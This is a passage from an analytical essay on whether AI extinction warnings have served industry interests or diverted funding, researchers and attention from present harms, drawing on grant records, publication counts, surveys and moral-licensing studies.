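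Others use "regulatory capture" to mean nearly the opposite. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which The Nation explains as seeking rules that would protect existing companies from competition. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation after Anthropic reported an AI-powered cyberattack. He told a worried senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", according to Fortune. He thought the aim was to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and which Meta was releasing at the time.

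Gebru and Khan expect fear to produce too little regulation, while Sacks and LeCun expect too much, aimed at the wrong people. The same policy can't fit both predictions. Federal policy has been closer to what Gebru and Khan expect, since the accord is voluntary. The state laws on frontier models are binding, but they apply to the largest models, so they mostly burden the companies said to have wanted them.

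In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), who are critics of the industry, read 100 news articles for signs that companies were bending AI regulation to their interests. They found 249 examples, including private meetings with officials, companies ignoring existing laws, and officials who moved into industry jobs. In 49 of the articles, someone justified such conduct with one of 11 recurring arguments.

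The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%, and appeals to competitiveness in 12%. National interest, including fear of losing a race with other countries, was also among the most common. None of the 11 arguments was about extinction. The argument closest to Gebru's charge, the case for self-regulation, was rare.

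This is striking because 26 of the articles came from the months around the 2023 UK summit, when extinction was a prominent topic. But Birhane and colleagues warn that their study is descriptive and can't show what causes capture. Three quarters of the articles came from Reuters, and the newest was from March 2025, so the study doesn't cover 2026. The method also involved a lot of judgement, and before discussing their answers, the two people who read each article had chosen exactly the same set of tactics for only 21 of the 100. One of the tactics, hyping technologies, might include some talk of superintelligence. Still, the study suggests that companies have mostly resisted regulation with the ordinary arguments that other industries use.

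Swoboda and colleagues, who defend the warnings, think executives have influence over AI policy because they already had money and power, and note that many signatories of the CAIS statement have no stake in AI companies. They also think frightening politicians would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because it might lead to more. As a sign that companies prefer silence, they cite whistleblowers who complained in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from telling regulators about safety risks.

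That example is fairly persuasive about OpenAI, but companies can do more than the general argument assumes. An executive can warn in public about a distant superintelligence, which makes the company look responsible, and still keep quiet about a specific safety failure last week because disclosing it could get the company sued.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* relies more on history. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, when he had no AI business. Altman asked for government regulation in early 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. The post also cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, in which about half put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more.

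These facts are strong evidence against the claim that executives made the danger up to sell products. They count less against Khan's objection, which is to what Amodei proposed. A belief held since 2013 can still become commercially useful in 2026, and a person who honestly fears a disaster may also honestly think their own company should be the one to prevent it. The accusation of profiting mostly fails against academics with no company ties, though they might still help companies without meaning to.

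It is uncertain whether the warnings have helped companies. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that they were terrible marketing, because politicians responded with calls for hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics of the companies can use the warnings too. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* quotes Anthropic's own draft prospectus on existential risk and demands that Congress block the sale until it has set up licensing, independent safety tests and liability.

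The same article reports that Anthropic hoped to raise more than $100 billion at a valuation near $2 trillion. The warnings had evidently not ruined the company's prospects. But this is poor evidence that the warnings raised its valuation, because investors were also looking at what its products could do.

Some computer scientists who doubt the extinction argument think that the people giving the warnings are sincere but mistaken, and that the warnings are counterproductive even for AI safety. They agree that governments spend far too little on preparing for catastrophes, including cyberattacks that AI makes worse, but doubt that more alarming warnings lead to better policy. For example, at least 11 high-level panels since 2009 have recommended ways to prepare for the next pandemic, but governments never carried out most of their recommendations.

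This position doesn't require guessing at anyone's motives. It also suggests that both sides may overestimate the warnings' effect. If governments ignored most of what experts told them about pandemics, which had already killed people, a one-sentence statement about AI may have had too little influence to divert much attention.

### When companies use the critique themselves

The claim that extinction warnings are a distraction can be useful to a company, as the warnings themselves may be. In June 2023 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, said that debating whether a superintelligence would wipe out humanity was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space". *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Gomez also attacked the pause letter, which he thought nobody could put into practice.

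Gomez wanted people to talk about bots that flood social media with propaganda and chatbots that give medical advice without a doctor's oversight. These are serious present harms, and Gomez said there was "real room for regulation". But his company, Cohere, sold AI models to businesses, so the cost of verifying that social media users are human would have fallen mainly on other companies. A pause in training bigger models could have limited what Cohere built.

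Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the same argument in November 2023, the month of the UK summit. He did not want immediate challenges to be "crowded out" by "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions". At the time, Meta was releasing open models, which governments might have restricted out of fear of extinction. Meta also had a poor record on a present harm, if the juries that Khan mentions were right about what it had concealed.

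None of this makes Gomez or Clegg wrong, just as Altman's business interests don't make extinction impossible. Gebru and the DAIR authors share Gomez and Clegg's conclusion but want much stricter rules for the whole industry. A fair way to distinguish the two uses of the critique is to look at which policies the speaker supports on present harms. Khan, for example, wants prosecutions and mandatory testing. A company that calls extinction a distraction but lobbies against a ban on algorithmic discrimination has shown that it was never very concerned about present harms.

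By 2026 the industry's main opponents of regulation often didn't use the critique. KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes how the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded a political fund that supports pro-AI candidates and campaigns against people who want regulation. Andreessen had argued in 2023 that fears of extinction and mass unemployment were both exaggerated. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose chips most AI companies use, opposed calls for a slowdown and wanted light regulation.

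*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) treats such enthusiasts as a third group, alongside people who warn of extinction and scholars who study present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev think any of the three groups' stories could narrow the range of policies that governments consider, though they analysed manifestos rather than decisions. In the American cases, the enthusiasts' story seems to have narrowed that range most. Trump revoked Biden's order in the name of innovation, Newsom vetoed a bill on extreme risks partly for that reason, and Colorado gave up its ban on algorithmic discrimination after similar objections.

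## Have the warnings drawn money and researchers away from present harms?

Many funders publish their grants, so money is easier to trace than a legislator's attention. When the CAIS statement came out in May 2023, Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told VentureBeat that worry is "in infinite supply" but research funding is not, and that the people most vocal about extinction were already among the best funded. Sara Hooker, who then ran the non-profit Cohere for AI, also said that the focus on extinction "displaces visibility and resources" for people working on the safety of models already in use.

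Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, pointed out that groups such as CAIS raise money by convincing donors that extinction is a real danger. He didn't question their sincerity, and he admitted that AI researchers like him have an incentive too, because they raise money by convincing governments and companies that better AI will improve medicine, the economy or national defence.

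### What would count as diversion?

A warning diverts money if it leads a funder to spend on extinction risk what would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. The clearest sign would be a foundation that cuts its grants to AI ethics groups and starts funding AI safety. A new donor who only ever cared about extinction would reduce the ethics groups' share of total funding without taking any money from them.

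Grant records can miss some diversion. Suppose a newly rich engineer wants to donate to a cause connected with AI, reads the scientists' warnings, and chooses work on extinction risk over work on surveillance. Surveillance researchers miss out on a grant, but because they never had it, no foundation's accounts show a cut.

### What the funders did

The Ford Foundation, a major funder of AI ethics groups, increased its yearly funding for two of them in August 2023, whereas a cut would have been good evidence for the critics. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It gave DAIR $1.10 million over two years, or about $550,000 a year, up from about $333,000 a year under a 2021 grant of $1 million over three years.

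Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided before the warnings became prominent. But ten American foundations had had time to react to the warnings by November 2023, when they announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. They did not say over how many years they would spend it.

In October 2025, ten foundations made a bigger pledge of $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists their first joint grants as $8 million for organisations, including $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute, and $10 million for a later open call.

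Some of this money will go to work quite unlike Gebru's, since the Council on Foreign Relations also got $500,000. Some of it may also come out of the foundations' other programmes, although MacArthur describes the investments as new. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* notes that the coalition includes supporters of the humanities and foundations that fight inequality. Any money they have moved from those causes has gone to work on AI's present harms.

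The biggest funder on the other side, by far, is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to AI safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund found $324.3 million for 2025 in Coefficient's grants database, reasonably close to the published figure.

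Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. The comparison is rough because both sides have other donors. Still, Riedl seems to have been right that groups working on extinction risk are better funded. That imbalance doesn't show that anyone diverted money, though it may be bad in itself.

Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The others include global health and farm animal welfare. If its AI safety grants had displaced other funding, malaria nets would be more likely than DAIR to have lost money. Even that doesn't seem to have happened, because the funder is also spending significantly more on health and animal welfare this year.

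Coefficient attributes its faster spending to rapid progress in AI, forecasts that very powerful systems may arrive sooner, and the need to prepare for a possible wave of new donors. It doesn't mention the scientists' statements. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly converted donors. If so, there can't have been many people like the engineer in the example. The new donors Coefficient hopes for would be a better test of whether the warnings divert money, because some may be choosing between the two kinds of work for the first time.

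The closest thing to diversion is a pair of grants from the Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists work on reducing risks from AI. The 2026 grant of $150,000 came under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", a heading that could presumably have covered work on surveillance or discrimination. But the two grants total less than 0.1% of the Humanity AI pledge.

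Coefficient has meanwhile moved a little in the other direction. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes Coefficient's offer of $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. Some of those effects have yet to occur, but they are very different from extinction.

None of these totals includes government research agencies, where a fixed budget makes diversion more likely than at a foundation whose spending is tripling.

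### Safety papers multiplied, and so did ethics papers

Papers are a rough guide to how researchers spend their time. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
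| AI ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers as a share of the two combined | 90% | 49% |

The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, and their share of all papers rose slightly, while the share of papers on neither subject fell. A critic can still point to the last row, where ethics falls from nine-tenths of the combined total to about half.

Ethics research might still have grown faster without the warnings. The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, about when the warnings would be expected to have an effect. The release of ChatGPT would explain the increase equally well, since it gave researchers a new kind of system to study and a reason to think it mattered.

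Most of the new safety papers weren't about extinction. Nearly three-quarters dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems that might resist, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Someone who studies interpretability may be worried about extinction, but their methods could also help explain why a hiring program rejects women.

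Silva and Oduro, who are critics of AI safety, draw a gloomier conclusion, with some reason. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and no safety paper named Black communities. If safety did take researchers from ethics, they would be unlikely to continue the same work in their new field. The counts are approximate. When a second language model repeated part of the classification, its results agreed only moderately with the first model's, after allowing for chance, on which papers were truly about safety or ethics.

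Money from x-risk funders doesn't explain most of the growth either. In a separate count of 954 safety papers at two big machine learning conferences in 2026, 150 had ties to a known safety organisation or funder. The count will have missed some ties, but most of the papers seem to have come from ordinary academic and company researchers. Those researchers might otherwise have studied bias, or they might have worked on making image generators faster.

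### Two communities that rarely write together

If many ethics researchers had moved into safety, the move might have changed whom they wrote papers with. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label each paper as safety, ethics or mixed, then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

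In the study, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. If two groups of roughly these sizes chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about half. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and for ethics researchers the figure was 68.2%. These are lower than 83.1% because a collaboration across the divide counts against both groups, but only once in the overall figure.

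The three percentages are exactly consistent if there are only two groups. Yet 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record, so Roytburg and Miller apparently either left them out of the calculation or assigned them to one of the two groups. The headline figure doesn't show how many researchers do both kinds of work. But a single paper with keywords from both lists was enough to give an author a mixed record, so 51% probably exaggerates the overlap.

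Roytburg and Miller's other results suggest a milder separation. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, against 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. They also stress that a few people connect the two fields, since 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that dependence on a few people comes from the shape of the network rather than the division between safety and ethics.

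The separation between the two communities is weak evidence against the idea that safety has drawn researchers away from ethics. Researchers who moved would probably keep some old co-authors and gain new ones, which would bring the communities closer. But separate communities can still compete for the same university posts, and a department that hires a safety researcher is less likely to also get ethics research.

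Roytburg and Miller pooled six years of papers, so their results can't show whether the gap widened after the 2023 warnings. Researchers who have published in both ethics and safety would be the best place to look for diversion. Sorting their papers by date would show how many moved from ethics to safety and how many moved the other way.

Co-authorship also doesn't show how the two sides get on. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the sides deal with each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalized coexistence and critical bridging. The first three would all produce few joint papers, but only confrontation closely resembles the quarrel of 2023.

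### Where new safety researchers come from

The number of people working on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, by one rough estimate. Many of the newcomers must have given up other work, but not necessarily in AI ethics. Coefficient Giving is trying to persuade staff at leading AI companies to start safety projects, and gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on safety. These efforts would draw people from AI companies and mathematics rather than from AI ethics. However, Coefficient also encourages the groups it funds to offer higher pay to compete for talent, and an ethics institute that relies on grants of $500,000 would struggle to match their salaries.

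There is much less evidence about students and new faculty. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the CAIS statement, well below the 70% of American voters who agreed in a poll the year before. But agreeing with the statement doesn't show what students will choose to work on. Dissertation topics and advertisements for university jobs would be better evidence, especially alongside a survey asking new doctoral students in AI safety what they had nearly studied instead.

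### What AI researchers worry about

The warnings could also have changed researchers' priorities, which might affect their later work. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey that asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

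This doesn't mean most researchers share the priorities of AI ethics. Bias got 4.5% and privacy 4.0%, hardly more than extinction. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, which x-risk advocates could fairly claim as their subject. The sample also may not be typical, since the survey team invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4%.

A survey question that allows only one answer doesn't show what respondents would have put second. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints that this survey leaned towards alarm, and O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities leaves no room for other concerns. Still, the two results are compatible, because a researcher can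 think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and worry more about fraud, which is certain to happen.

AI risk specialists don't agree on a priority either. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to pick their three biggest concerns for the next five years from a list of 24 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by the centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). DAIR had accused the pause letter of ignoring concentrated power, among other harms.

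In a survey conducted before the warnings, researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML rated preventing bias in criminal justice among their top five issues for AI governance. They were rating a list of issues, so the results can't be compared directly with the answers from 2024. The 2024 survey is more than two years old and came before AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Asking its question again would show whether extinction is still the main worry of only 3% of respondents.

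## Does signing a statement take the place of changing one's own work?

Signing an extinction statement doesn't commit researchers to changing their own work. Some critics suspect it even makes them less likely to, because a professor who has signed can already feel, or at least look, responsible. Any such effect would have to come through the signer's conscience or reputation, since signing takes only a minute or two, too little time to displace better work.

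Psychologists call the suspected effect moral licensing, the tendency to feel excused from further good acts after doing one. If it applies here, a machine learning professor who signs will then do less about AI's risks than a similar professor who doesn't. The signer might accept a surveillance project that they would once have turned down. But signing could also commit people to do more. A professor who has publicly called preventing extinction a global priority may want to act accordingly and move into safety research.

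It's also possible that signing only expresses what someone already thinks and has no effect on what they do next. Signatories might still do more about AI's risks than their colleagues, but only because they were more worried before they signed. A count of signatories who later moved into safety research therefore can't show whether signing influenced them.

### What the pause letter's signatories wanted

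A signature can be misleading even about what the signer thinks. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described.

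Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought its request and reasoning were both wrong, but saw that the famous names could give it public impact. One anonymous signatory admitted to not having read the whole letter.

Most of the signatories wanted to influence somebody else. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious when competitors were rushing ahead. Others wanted regulators to act, including Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, who thought regulators would make a difference and a thousand signatures would not. Nearly all wanted the public to pay attention. They worried about misinformation, phishing emails, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, job losses, the concentration of power and the use of AI in war.

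These answers weaken the charge that people who sign such letters don't care about present harms. They also give critics a better complaint, that newspapers and politicians could count Vardi's name as support for a warning he didn't share. The CAIS statement leaves less room for this because it is a single sentence, so people can't sign it while disagreeing with most of what it says. But one signatory may think the chance of extinction is 1% and another 50%.

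The sample was small, and about three-quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed did not reply. The interviews took place after the letter had drawn heavy criticism, so some signatories may have wanted to distance themselves from its more dramatic parts. Because the students interviewed people within two months of the letter, they couldn't have found out whether signing changed anyone's work in the longer run.

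Some signatories criticised their own profession. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, said that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge wouldn't just build it and let the public try it. But the most direct admission of responsibility came from Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft vice president who had not signed the letter. He told the students he regretted that his team had released an early open-source face recognition system in 2015 without considering that government agencies might use it to harm citizens.

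### Petitions and later donations

Critics of online petitions call them "slacktivism", or activism for slackers, and argue that signing satisfies people's urge to help without achieving anything. Lee and Hsieh (2013), in *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?*, tested this soon after the July 2012 mass shooting at a Colorado cinema. They recruited Americans online and showed each a real petition to the White House that matched their views, for or against a ban on assault rifles. They invited about two-thirds of them to sign, while the rest, the control group, only read it.

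Participants then decided how much of a $5 bonus they would give to charity if they won it. Half could give to a gun control or gun rights group on their own side, and the other half to an education charity. The table shows how many of the 759 people in the analysis offered any money.

| Group | Charity related to the petition | Education charity |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 46% (53 of 114) | 59% (68 of 116) |
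| Invited and signed | 63% (107 of 170) | 64% (101 of 159) |
| Invited and did not sign | 42% (40 of 96) | 55% (57 of 104) |
| Everyone invited | 55% (147 of 266) | 60% (158 of 263) |

People who signed were clearly more willing than the control group to give to the related charity, even after Lee and Hsieh allowed for differences in age, education and strength of opinion. Signing made no significant difference to donations to the education charity. It did not make people less willing to give to either charity, contrary to what moral licensing would predict.

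However, participants chose whether to sign, and the keenest were probably the most likely to sign. Only the invitation was random, so the fairest comparison is between the control group and everyone invited. For the related charity, the figures are then 46% for the control group and 55% for those invited, a gap that could be chance (P is about 0.12). Across both charities, people invited to sign offered significantly more on average, $1.25 against $0.98. So the invitation evidently didn't make people less generous, but the evidence that signing makes them do more for the same cause is weaker than it looks.

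The stakes were also tiny. Participants had a one in ten chance of winning the bonus, so even someone who offered all of it gave up only 50 cents on average. A professor who abandons a line of research may lose grants, students and years of work. Lee and Hsieh also asked about ten kinds of future action. Signing increased people's intention to sign more petitions and write to the government, but not to volunteer, protest or do any of the other six. If academics are similar, signing one statement may mainly make them more likely to sign another.

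In 2014, Kristofferson and co-authors gave some people a pin to wear openly in support of a cause and others a pin in a small envelope, then asked for more substantial help. Public supporters gave less than private ones, which the researchers interpreted as slacktivism. But as Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022) point out in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, in two of the studies neither kind of support made a significant difference compared with doing nothing first. The gap could therefore mean that private support made people more helpful, rather than that public support made them less helpful.

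Moussaoui and colleagues thought the signer's motive might determine whether signing takes the place of further action. In one of their three experiments, 154 people at a Swiss university read a story meant to make them think either about helping others or about making a good impression. Half of each group then wrote a slogan promoting blood donation. In the good-impression group, the slogan writers were less likely to say later that they had tried to give blood. But the estimate was very imprecise, compatible with anything from a slight reduction to an enormous one.

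When the researchers combined all three experiments, a small act of support increased later support by 0.31 standard deviations among people thinking about helping and reduced it by 0.26 among people thinking about the impression they made. Both uncertainty ranges included zero, and the researchers called the results undetermined. If the pattern is real, signing could make professors who care about the risk more likely to change their own work, and those who mainly want to look good less likely to. An average over all signatories might then show no effect.

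### How strong is the evidence for moral licensing?

Moral licensing, in which a good deed leads to fewer good deeds later, has replicated poorly. In *Moral Licensing* (2024), Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues reran a random selection of published studies online, with samples two and a half times as large. Of the 25 findings they checked, 73% had originally shown licensing. In the repeats, only 8% did, while 20% showed the opposite and 72% showed no effect.

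They could only repeat studies that work online, which may matter a great deal. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and separated those in which participants were observed from those in which they weren't. After the researchers corrected for journals' preference for positive results, licensing disappeared when people were unobserved. When people were observed, the effect was substantial, at about half a standard deviation. Rotella and colleagues think people relax after a good deed more because others already think well of them than because their own conscience is clear.

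This is the best evidence for the critics' suspicion, because a scientist signs an open letter in front of the whole profession. Someone who wants a reputation for responsibility can get part of it from the letter and may feel less need to earn the rest. But colleagues can also see what a signatory does next. *Letting People Off the Hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010) found that observers excused blatant wrongdoing only when it was unrelated to the earlier good deed. When both concerned the same subject, observers saw the person as a hypocrite. An AI researcher who signs a warning about AI and then does reckless AI research would probably not get much credit for the signature.

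What signing is supposed to excuse also matters. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined 217 results from experiments with more than 31,000 people. A good deed reliably made people behave worse afterwards only in studies that gave them a chance to do something bad, such as cheating, and the effect was small. It didn't reliably make people less willing to do another good deed. By analogy, signing might make a professor slightly more willing to accept a surveillance contract, but there is little reason to expect it to discourage them from doing safety research.

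Ferguson and colleagues found that good deeds reliably led to more good deeds only in "foot-in-the-door" studies, in which someone agrees to a small request and then receives a larger one. The organisers of the extinction statements had long lists of researchers who had just agreed to a small request, and could then have asked each of them to publish a yearly account of how other people might misuse their work. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again in 2025, but that request was hardly larger than the first.

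Nearly all this evidence comes from ordinary people making small choices soon after a small good deed. A professor's research depends on years of training, existing grants and the skills their students already have. These would probably outweigh any feeling of licence or commitment left over from signing a letter.

### Pledges that other people can check

Researchers have sometimes signed pledges to change their own work. In 2012, academics angry about the publisher Elsevier's prices and practices began signing a public pledge called the Cost of Knowledge. Nearly 16,000 signed, and more than 80% promised not to publish in Elsevier's journals. Heyman, Moors and Storms checked whether about 500 chemists and 500 psychologists had kept that promise up to four years later (*On the Cost of Knowledge*, 2016).

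Heyman and colleagues couldn't identify 21% of the signatories, and found no publications since signing for another 19%. Of the rest, 38% had published with Elsevier after promising not to. Chemists did so more often than psychologists. Some may have had little say in where the paper went, since many were neither the first nor the last author. Others may not have realised that Elsevier owned the journal. The researchers therefore thought the 38% was too harsh a measure of broken promises, though they expected it to grow with time.

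The result is more encouraging than it sounds, because at least 62% of the signatories who were still publishing had kept a promise that could have harmed their careers, even though nobody could have punished them for breaking it. But some of them might have avoided Elsevier anyway. The study had no comparison group of similar chemists and psychologists who hadn't signed, so it can't show how much the pledge affected their behavior.

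The boycott also had some effect on Elsevier, which withdrew its support for an American bill that would have restricted open access to research. The entire editorial board of the Elsevier journal *Lingua* resigned and started an open-access journal. But Heyman and colleagues estimated that only about 5,000 researchers were clearly keeping the pledge, too few to make the company change much more. They compared the boycott to a social dilemma, because each signatory gains by publishing in a prestigious Elsevier journal while everyone else stays away. An AI company similarly gains by continuing to train models while its rivals pause.

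In April 2018, more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of the Korean university KAIST, which had opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The researchers, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it on research until its president gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He gave that assurance, and they called off the boycott within days.

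The KAIST boycott named an institution, a demand and a sanction that the signatories could carry out themselves. It also showed academics acting together against a possible harm from AI research at a university. But it was much easier than stopping work on advanced AI. KAIST said it had never intended to build autonomous weapons, so it could easily give the assurance the signatories wanted, and they didn't have to keep up the boycott for long. They also gave up only collaborations with another university and didn't change their own research.

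A comparable pledge on extinction would be harder to write, since few academics can train the largest models and much of their work has many uses. A pledge on present harms would be easier. Computer vision researchers could promise not to use footage filmed without consent, and others could check their papers, as Heyman and colleagues did with the chemists' papers.

### Kyunghyun Cho's case for not signing

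Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, has never signed any of these letters. Cho once worked under Bengio and helped develop neural machine translation, an early step toward the design behind ChatGPT. After the CAIS statement, he told VentureBeat that he was careful about what he signed and didn't know why other people signed "so lightly".

Cho doesn't tell people how dangerous he thinks AI is, partly because his authority is "not well-calibrated", by which he means that people may trust an eminent researcher's predictions too much. Success in building translation software doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction, and scientists can reasonably disagree about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be.

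He also objects to treating a few people as "hero scientists". Organisers put Hinton and Bengio at the top of the list, and journalists then write as if the two had created AI, although thousands of people built it over decades. But putting famous people first is not unusual, and is probably a large part of why people read the list.

Cho also agrees with the diversion critique. He thought that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". When he read the transcript of the US Senate's spring 2023 hearings on AI, he was sad to find no proposals for addressing the harm AI was already doing or for using its benefits. When a senator raised military AI, Altman had no suggestions for regulating it.

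Cho tries to show students and junior colleagues work that brings small but real benefits, instead of relying on a letter. He spends half his time at the biotechnology company Genentech, where he uses AI to design antibodies and drugs. He also wants schools to teach the basic ideas behind AI, so that people are less impressed by stories in which it kills everybody or cures everything.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks scientists have to make grand declarations to be responsible. But designing drugs doesn't reduce present harms such as wrongful arrests, and Cho doesn't claim it does. A researcher who wanted to apply his approach to those harms could test a face recognition system for a defence lawyer, or help a union find out how an employer's software ranks its staff. Cho's approach also wouldn't suit someone who thinks extinction is likely, because keeping quiet out of modesty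 would mean withholding a warning that other people might need.

### What prominent signatories did

Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023, saying that he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers. He signed the CAIS statement later that month, so signing can't have caused him to leave, and both decisions probably came from the same change of mind. He gave up a senior post, though at 75, an age when most people have retired.

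Before 2023, Bengio worked on the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI that covers privacy, fairness and democratic participation. He signed the pause letter and the CAIS statement in 2023. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. In October 2026 he urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier AI companies.

Bengio's move to safety research is hard to reconcile with the idea that signing excuses people from doing anything else. A critic could still say that concern about extinction has diverted Bengio himself, since he once worked on principles about present harms and now works mainly on catastrophic ones. But he spent most of his earlier career making neural networks more capable, so his safety research has more plausibly replaced that work. It is also unclear whether he committed himself to a new course by signing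 or had already chosen one.

A safety researcher who left Google DeepMind says autonomous weapons were the reason, but still ranks extinction as the most important risk from AI. Evidently, a person can worry about extinction and still give up a job over a more immediate harm.

The heads of the leading AI companies are the usual examples of signatories who changed nothing. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the CAIS statement, and their companies went on to build much more powerful models. They didn't break a promise, because the statement contained no request to companies. They could argue that if they stopped, less careful competitors would take their place. That may be true, but it is a convenient belief for someone who runs an AI company, and each of their rivals can hold it too.

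Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month. Its first chatbot, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4, so he could say that he had kept to the letter's terms. But it was unusual for someone who had signed a warning about an "out-of-control race" to enter that race during the proposed six-month pause.

These few cases can't represent the hundreds of academics who signed. Journalists report it when a famous scientist resigns or a billionaire contradicts himself, but not when a robotics professor signs a statement and keeps teaching the same course. Most signatories may have carried on much as before. Criticizing them for that would be fair only if they ought to have changed something in their work, and many may have had nothing they needed to change.

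### Does inconsistency undermine the warning?

Soon after Hinton resigned from Google, Meredith Whittaker criticised him for showing no solidarity, while he worked there, with Timnit Gebru and others who took bigger risks much earlier in their careers. Whittaker had helped organise a mass walkout at Google in 2018 and left the company the next year. Google forced Gebru out in December 2020 after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. When an interviewer asked Hinton about Gebru in May 2023, he said her concerns were not as existentially serious as machines taking over.

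Hinton's answer supports the critics in one respect. He was one of the most respected people at Google, and would have suffered much less for speaking publicly than Gebru did. He later distinguished her concerns from his by saying that extinction was more serious. But that can't explain his silence in 2020, because by his own account he became alarmed about extinction only in 2023. He must have had another reason, perhaps loyalty to the company or lack of interest.

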